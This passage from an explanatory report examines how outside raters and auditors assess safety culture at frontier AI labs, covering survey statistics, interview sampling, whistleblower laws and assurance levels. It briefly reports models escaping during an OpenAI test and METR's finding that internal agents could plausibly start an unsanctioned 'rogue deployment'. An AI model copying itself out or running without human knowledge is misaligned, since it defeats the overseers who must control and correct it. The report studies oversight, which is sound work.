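The high overall agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the raters share evidence. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety-frameworks domain, though the institute's own experts did the grading. Leaving that domain out doesn't change the order of the five companies, but both raters still read many of the same company documents. SaferAI also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, whereas the institute considered the later version with the weaker pause pledge.

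Neither rater has shown that its graders agree with each other. At SaferAI, one researcher scored the governance items and another scored everything else. Two more then reviewed all the scores, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI did not report how often the reviewers initially disagreed, but it published its reasoning for all 780 scores, so others could score the same frameworks independently and measure how well their scores agree with SaferAI's.

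The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which makes that calculation impossible. An average of C could mean that everyone chose C or that the panel split between B and D. Suppose four people graded each domain, and their grades scattered around the average with a standard deviation of 0.7, which is the distance from B to C+. If all 24 grades for a company were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two companies would be about

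$$1.96 \times 0.7 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{24}} \approx 0.40$$

The gaps between Anthropic and OpenAI (0.38) and between OpenAI and Google DeepMind (0.27) would both be within it, while Meta would be clearly behind all three. These inputs are invented, but the institute could replace them with real ones by publishing the grades without the graders' names.

Small changes between editions deserve the same caution. The institute's table shows OpenAI falling from C+ to C since the previous edition, but OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and the grade is still given as C+ in the accompanying text. The newer edition also had one more panel member and two more indicators.

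### What the institute had recorded about OpenAI

The institute stopped collecting evidence about seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Its ranking placed OpenAI second overall and first for risk assessment, where graders praised the breadth of its tests. The ranking gave readers no reason to worry more about OpenAI than about most of its competitors.

The details were more useful. OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad internal use. The company had also written that strong hacking ability could remove a key obstacle to some internal risks, and that a model inclined to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage research "could plausibly succeed". The institute criticised the late testing and the rule that lets OpenAI's leaders override its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews risks.

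This warning was relevant, but it did not predict the break-in. The models escaped during a test, and none of the survey's three questions about internal deployment covered how companies isolate their test environments. OpenAI had also described a system that monitored its internal coding agents. The two employees whose emails later reached the *New York Times* were less satisfied with the company's monitoring of tests. Both accounts can be true, because OpenAI's published account covered standard coding work, and the institute had no way of learning about the employees' account.

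OpenAI's frankness also gave graders something to criticise, unlike the silence of the four companies that ignored the survey. The ranking as a whole did not separate labs with break-ins from labs without them either. The four highest-rated companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have all disclosed one. This doesn't show that the ratings are reversed, since labs differ in how hard they search for break-ins and how much they publish, but it does mean that the summer's incidents are not evidence that the ratings work.

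### Whether ratings change what labs disclose

Raters argue that public comparisons push companies to reveal more, which would make ratings useful even if they don't predict accidents. According to SaferAI, a company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company that calls one of these commitments impractical has to explain why a competitor has already made it.

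Disclosure has increased a little. In the summer of 2025, AIWI found that OpenAI was the only one of six major AI companies that had published its whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after public pressure over its exit agreements. The institute had also called for companies to publish these policies. A year later, Anthropic had published one too. The Information reports that OpenAI then updated its policy after similar steps by Anthropic, and suggests that this could put pressure on other companies. The raters hope for this kind of competition. But new laws in California and the EU also covered whistleblowers at AI companies, so the campaigners and raters may deserve only part of the credit.

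One company, which The Information does not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. Ratings did not stop xAI and Google DeepMind from weakening their commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight bodies with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Few outsiders would have known about these changes if SaferAI had not compared the versions line by line. It noticed them because it had scored the earlier versions, and it lowered both companies' scores.

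*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites thin evidence for the effect of ratings. Of the four works it lists, two are about how social responsibility attracts employees, one is about naming and shaming corporate offenders, and one is a study of contraceptive use among Nigerian teenagers, presumably cited by mistake. A better test would check whether companies improve more on items that raters score publicly than on similar items that raters track privately.

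So far, companies have published policies, which are easy to write, but not results. AIWI also asked for the number of reports received and resolved, complaints of retaliation, and how well staff know and trust the system. The institute's row of zeros a year later suggests that no lab has complied. The request is practical, since the institute names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens among the large companies that are open about their internal reporting systems, including by publishing annual statistics.

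## How an independent evaluator could assess an AI lab

An evaluator could collect six kinds of evidence about a lab's safety culture. They differ in how well they predict the lab's behaviour, how much access they require and how easily the lab could improve the result without changing that behaviour.

| Indicator | What it measures | Evidence that it predicts conduct | Access needed | Ease of gaming |
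|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey scores | Safety climate | Modest in other industries (a correlation of about −0.24 with later injuries), none from AI labs | Staff list and the lab's consent | Fairly easy |
| Gap between managers' and other staff's answers | Whether leaders know what staff experience | Indirect: in two hospital studies, frontline answers matched complications better than managers' answers did | Survey answers by job level | Harder, because junior staff would have to change their answers |
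| Fate of raised concerns | Whether speaking up leads to action | Suggestive: companies with busier hotlines later faced fewer lawsuits | Reporting logs and interviews with people who reported | Easy if the evaluator sees only the log |
| Decisions where safety cost something | Priorities under pressure | Untested across companies, but the decision is itself conduct | Schedules, test results and minutes | Hard, though a lab can relabel a delay |
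| Departures | Whether well-informed people have lost confidence | Thin | Press reports, or interviews with leavers | Hard to prevent, easy to silence |
| Policy text | What the lab promises | Very weak on its own | None | Very easy |

The indicators that are hardest to game have little statistical support, because nobody has collected them at enough companies to test them. Surveys have decades of data behind them, but all of it comes from other industries. It therefore makes sense to use a survey to decide where to look, then records and interviews to find out what happened there.

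A lab's safety policy is worth reading as a list of promises to check. For example, xAI promises in its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, that employees can anonymously report non-compliance. An auditor inside the company could find out in a day whether any employee has done so.

### Write down the predictions first

Evaluators who decide what counts as a failure after seeing the evidence can make almost any verdict look right. Before the assessment starts, evaluators should therefore list events that might happen at the lab in the next year, such as the lab loosening a commitment, releasing a model before finishing a required test, or learning of a serious incident from an outsider. After the assessment, they give each event a probability and give the list to a university or regulator, which publishes it a year later.

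The Brier score measures how good such forecasts were. If $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then over $N$ events

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

A second team should forecast the same events using only public information. If the team with inside access does no better, its interviews and surveys added nothing useful. Thirty predictions at each of five labs would give 150 forecasts to compare. Because events at the same lab are related, these would provide less evidence than 150 independent tests, but still more than one correlation across nine companies.

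Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing before the science can support it, because companies do not make structured claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. This is a strong objection to an audit that declares a model safe. It is a weaker objection to a prediction that outside testers will finish before staff start using the model, because anyone with the lab's records can check it.

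### Run a survey that the lab does not administer

The evaluator needs a complete staff list with departments and job levels. Each person gets a single-use link to open on their own device. The raw answers go to the evaluator's servers, and the lab sees only totals. The list lets the evaluator calculate a response rate and keep out impostors, both of which are hard to do in AIWI's survey with Coventry University. To send reminders, the evaluator also needs a record of who has answered, and should store it separately from the answers.

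As in the NRC's interviews, the questions should be about events, for example "Has your team shortened a required test in the past six months?"

A survey of a lab's safety culture could easily have the same faults as a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026), the independent evaluation group, reviewed the report and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and the way it framed them. It also pointed to its own earlier research, which had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar surveys.

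Non-response is a bigger problem. Suppose that a share $r$ of staff answer, and a share $p$ of those agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. At one extreme, everyone who stayed silent would have disagreed, and at the other, they would all have agreed. So

$$rp \;\le\; \text{true agreement} \;\le\; rp + (1-r)$$

If 30% answer and 80% of them agree, true agreement lies somewhere between 24% and 94%.

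| Response rate | True agreement if 80% of respondents agree |
|---|---|
| 30% | 24% to 94% |
| 41% (the best of Sheedy and Griffin's three banks) | 33% to 92% |
| 60% | 48% to 88% |
| 80% (what the NRC expects for surveys handed out in person) | 64% to 84% |
| 87.5% | 70% to 82.5% |

If 80% of respondents agree, 87.5% of staff must respond (0.70 ÷ 0.80) to guarantee that a lab meets the Future of Life Institute's 70% mark. Very few voluntary surveys reach that response rate.

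These bounds are worst cases, and it would be odd if every silent employee disagreed. The evaluator can make them more useful by reporting what a reader would have to believe. At a 30% response rate, the lab reaches 70% only if at least 66% of the silent staff would have agreed:

$$\frac{0.70-0.24}{0.70} \approx 0.66$$

A better solution is to ask some of them. At a lab of 400 people, a 30% response rate means that 120 answer, 96 of them agree and 280 stay silent. The evaluator picks 40 of the 280 at random and persists until all of them respond. If 20 agree, the estimate for the whole lab is

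$$\frac{96 + 280 \times 0.5}{400} = 59\%$$

with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. Forty conversations have reduced a 70-point range to about 20 points, provided that people are as honest in person as they would have been online.

### Protect people in small teams

Survey reports usually omit results for small groups, but readers can sometimes work them out by subtraction. Suppose everyone at the 400-person lab answers, and the evaluator reports that 304 people feel safe raising concerns, including 301 of the 390 outside the safety team. Anyone can work out that only 3 of the 10 safety staff feel safe. To prevent this, the evaluator has to withhold results for at least two groups or merge the safety team with another. Unanimous answers are also a risk, because if all ten members of a team say they fear reprisals, their manager knows what each one said.

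Since the 1960s, survey researchers have used randomised response for sensitive questions. Each person privately tosses a coin, then answers truthfully on heads and says "yes" regardless on tails. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about any individual, but if a share $\lambda$ of the group says "yes", the estimated true share is $2\lambda - 1$. If 40% of the 400 staff fear reprisals and everyone takes part, the coin tosses add a margin of error of about 8 points. For the ten-person safety team, the margin is about 48 points, which is too large for the estimate to be useful.

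The method protects people in large groups but can't measure small ones. For a small team, the evaluator has to rely on interviews, then look for records that support the same finding. If a researcher says that managers cut a test from three weeks to four days, the published report can give the planned and actual dates, which dozens of people could have known, without mentioning that anyone on the team complained.

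### Choose the interviewees

The evaluator draws names at random from the full staff list, as in the NRC's audits. The list should include contractors, and the evaluator compares it with payroll totals to check that nobody is missing. Safety, security and release teams need a larger share of the interviews than sales does.

The list should also include people who left in the past two years. Suppose that 80 researchers and safety staff have left, eight of them because managers overrode a safety concern. If the evaluator interviews 20 of the 80 at random, the chance of interviewing at least one of the eight is about 91%. Random selection matters because leavers who volunteer are more likely to have a grievance, while those the lab suggests are more likely to be friendly to it. The lab must confirm in writing that exit agreements don't apply to these conversations.

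### Trace a few release decisions

Next, the evaluator asks for a list of every release in the past year, including models released only to the lab's own staff and releases it postponed or cancelled. Three releases chosen at random, plus one that interviewees keep mentioning, would be a manageable sample. Decisions made before anyone discussed an audit are the best to examine, because nobody wrote the minutes with an auditor in mind.

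For each release, the evaluator reconstructs the timeline from the original schedule, dated test results, messages and meeting minutes. The evaluator should then be able to establish who objected, what they knew at the time, who could have stopped the release and whether its date changed. According to the Future of Life Institute, it is unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of its executives. One well-documented disagreement over a release would probably make this clear.

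The evaluator should also count how often someone responsible for safety recommended waiting and how often the lab waited, since outsiders know only about the pauses that were announced.

### Follow concerns from report to resolution

A lab's log of concerns includes only what people chose to report. Interviews supply a second list, and the overlap between the two gives a rough idea of what both missed. Suppose the log contains 40 concerns from the past year, interviewees describe 20, and 8 appear on both lists. The log then seems to capture 8 in 20, or 40%, of concerns, so the estimated total is

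$$\frac{40 \times 20}{8} = 100$$

Ecologists use the same method to count fish. It assumes that interviewees are equally likely to mention a concern whether or not it is in the log. But people willing to use the channel are probably also more willing to talk to an evaluator. This increases the overlap between the log and the interviews, so the estimate of 100 is more likely to be too low than too high.

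The evaluator then follows a sample from both lists to find out who investigated, how long it took, and what the lab changed. The person who raised the concern may disagree that the lab resolved it, so the evaluator should ask them as well as read the file. Comparing their pay, role and performance ratings over the following year with those of similar colleagues may reveal retaliation that nobody has complained about.

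### Repeat the assessment and publish the uncertainty

Brundage and colleagues suggest a deep review of things that change slowly, such as culture, once or twice a year, with extra reviews after major releases and incidents. Bergman's data from chemical sites supported quarterly surveys. A reasonable compromise is a full assessment each year and a survey of the same five or six questions each quarter. More frequent surveys would tire people out, and every drop in the response rate widens the bounds on the results.

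The published report should state how confident the evaluator is in each finding, because the findings will rest on different kinds of evidence. "The lab replied to 31 of 40 logged concerns within a month" is a fact that a second auditor can check. "Engineers trust the reporting channel more than safety staff do" depends on who answered and how honestly. "There is a 60% chance that the lab will delay its next release if the safety team asks" is a forecast that may prove inaccurate. A single score would combine all three and hide which findings have weak support.

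Readers also need a list of what the lab refused to provide. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company withholds access without adequate justification, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a lab could get a better assessment by withholding a damaging file than by handing it over.

### What European law allows

The most detailed official text on risk culture at AI labs is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025. Measure 8.3 commits signatories to promoting "a healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators:

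- Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework clearly to staff.
- Staff can communicate openly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- People who assess risk have the incentives and independence to do so without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
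- Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately.
- The company informs workers of its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These match the evidence an evaluator would want, and the survey item covers more than fear. But they are only examples, joined by "and/or", so a signatory could skip the survey. The measure does not specify who should run a survey, how many people must answer or whether the company must publish the results.

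Other parts of the code would help with tracing decisions. Before putting a model on the market, signatories normally give the Commission's AI Office a report that explains how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. They also keep a record of key decisions about risk to show the office on request. Management has to check whether the people responsible for risk get enough staff, money, information and computing power. An outside evaluator has no right to any of these records and may see only a summary.

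Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The AI Act also lets it appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations, which is one way for an outsider to get legal backing. However, this power concerns evaluations of models, and it is much less clear whether the Commission could use it to survey or interview a lab's staff.

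### American laws and pledges

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic risks and violations of the law. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that both laws combine whistleblower protections with internal reporting mechanisms.

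The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires the company to send anyone who makes a report through the reporting channel monthly updates on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, the company must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. These duties should produce dated records that an evaluator could check.

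But the company only has to open the channel to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices that someone shortened a test may not qualify. The law also exempts employees' reports from freedom-of-information requests, which protects the employees but prevents outsiders from using the reports without the company's help.

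From 1 January 2028, Illinois will also require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that neither California nor New York has this requirement. The auditor checks compliance with the part of the law about safety frameworks and transparency. The reporting channel is in a different part, so an auditor could complete the required work without asking what happened to any concern an employee raised.

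The audit could still produce some evidence about culture. The auditor must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has empowered the senior people responsible for them. The auditor gets access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, but the law doesn't mention interviews or surveys. The company can restrict note-taking and make auditors read documents on its premises.

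Neither the company nor its auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that produced false reports in the Gujarat trial. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company required to have an audit.

Until 2028, audits of American AI labs depend on voluntary pledges. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. The pledges set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

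### Four levels of assurance

A company can truthfully say it has been audited whether the audit was a three-week test of one model or a three-year investigation. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Their January 2026 estimates of dates and costs are rough.

| Level | Length | Whom auditors interview | Readiness | Cost |
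|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Key staff, about governance and reporting lines | Achievable now | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Staff in safety, security, policy and product, about how decisions are made in practice | Early to mid-2026 | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Anyone relevant, as part of ongoing oversight that includes a safety culture assessment | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |
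| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Staff at short notice, by several independently selected teams | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 | Possibly several million dollars a year |

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of its tests and compare its policies with release checklists, decision records and interviews. An AAL-2 audit can find negligence and cherry-picked results, but probably not deliberate, long-running concealment. AAL-4 is meant to withstand a determined attempt to cheat, and would include rewards for whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power.

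A safety culture assessment is named only at AAL-3, but the main obstacles to AAL-3 seem to be technical, such as continuous automated monitoring and tamper-resistant records of how a lab uses its computing power. An evaluator can run a survey or follow up a complaint without either, as nuclear inspectors have done for years when assessing culture. Labs could therefore allow a culture assessment now, with the access that AAL-2 provides.

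The result would still have the weaknesses of AAL-2. Auditors at that level assume the company is not actively deceiving them, but a culture assessment should establish, among other things, whether a lab is candid about bad news. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the company to pay for the audit.

### What outside assessors have examined so far

No published audit of a frontier lab appears to have focused on safety culture. The closest work covers models and the controls around them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw some non-public information. METR concluded that agents used inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge.

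In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, which comes much closer to assessing safety culture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started receiving this access. Six METR employees now work in the company's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first assessment METR lists from October covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

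People who spend months in an office can learn things they would miss on a two-week visit, such as whose objections managers take seriously. Schein thought becoming an insider was one of the few ways to understand a culture. METR specialises in testing models, though, so it would probably need help from organisational researchers to turn such observations into a sound assessment.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too little independence, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its power,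 since a bank can't remove its examiners.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements provide less than the employee-level access Altman pledged in September.

### Secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some information from outsiders, since a model's design details are valuable to competitors and a description of a security weakness could help an attacker. On 13 October, Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that both companies had tried to control what independent auditors published. Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

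Two days later, Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and information about model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the company removed.

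Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for withholding a culture assessment than a report about models, because a culture assessment rarely needs to describe a model's architecture. Legal privilege is more of a problem, because lawyers often handle complaints of retaliation. A lab that sends every such complaint to its lawyers could keep the most revealing files out of the report without breaking any rule. The evaluator should agree with the lab beforehand that the number of complaints, their dates and their outcomes can be published, even if the lawyers' advice cannot.

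### Gaming once scores matter

People have little reason to cheat on a survey until it has consequences. If regulators or investors start to rely on the score, managers will try to raise it, and the easiest ways to do that don't involve safety. A 400-person lab with 65% agreement needs 20 more people to agree to reach 70%. A manager could win them over by remarking that a bad result would bring more inspections.

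Changing who answers a survey is even easier. Suppose that 200 of the 400 staff feel safe raising concerns and 200 do not. If team leaders persuade 150 of the first group to respond, and only 50 of the second group do, the published figure is 75% even though everyone answered honestly. The non-response bounds would show how unreliable this figure is, because with half the staff missing, true agreement could be anywhere from 37.5% to 87.5%.

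A lab can game other indicators too. It can mark concerns as resolved without fixing anything, which the evaluator can catch by asking the people who raised them. It can also pass off an unplanned delay as caution, which the evaluator can catch by reading the original schedule. Changing some of the survey questions each time makes it harder to coach staff, and comparing their answers with records reveals whether coaching has worked. If 90% of a team say that nobody shortens tests, but 12 of the last 30 tests in the logs ended early, the team probably does shorten tests, and the evaluator has reason to trust its other survey answers less.

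### Too few qualified auditors

News coverage has raised doubts about whether evaluators are ready. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the state of evaluation science and the field's independence. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, warns that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

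These problems are less severe for culture. A new model can make last year's capability test obsolete, but an auditor reads minutes and interviews engineers in much the same way as before. The number of people required also seems manageable. The NRC allows up to 520 hours for its culture work at a troubled nuclear plant, after the owner has commissioned its own assessment. If an AI lab needed three times as long because nobody had done that first step, nine labs would take

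$$9 \times 3 \times 520 = 14{,}040 \text{ hours}$$

a year, or about seven people working full-time.

Money should not be the main obstacle either. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI, the nonprofit Brundage founded to promote AI audits, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per person per year. At that rate, seven people would cost about $3.2 million a year. Brundage sees AVERI as a think tank and expects existing accounting, assurance and testing firms, or new companies, to do the audits.

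The main difficulty is finding the right mix of people. Former nuclear inspectors and bank supervisors know how to interview frightened employees. AI researchers know which test results matter, but many have friends at the labs or hope to work there. The obvious solution is to put both groups on the same team, and Brundage and colleagues already expect lead auditors to bring in specialists.

### Whether scrutiny makes people less candid

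If staff know that an auditor will read their minutes and messages, they may stop writing down objections. A researcher who would have sent a blunt message about a failed test might instead raise it in person, which leaves no record and makes it easier for managers to ignore. An audit could then make the lab less safe as well as harder to assess.

The evaluator can check for this by counting the objections recorded for each release before and after the lab announced the audit. A fall from six per release to one would be a warning, though the lab might also have had fewer problems. Legal protection should also help. Illinois exempts auditors' working notes held by the state agency or the attorney general from freedom-of-information requests, so a journalist could not use such a request to find out what an engineer said in an interview.

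Staff also need to know that they are allowed to talk. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. OpenAI's staff have more reason to hesitate after the company dismissed three researchers over an alleged leak to an outside safety organisation. Before its new assessors start interviews, OpenAI should tell employees in writing what they may discuss.
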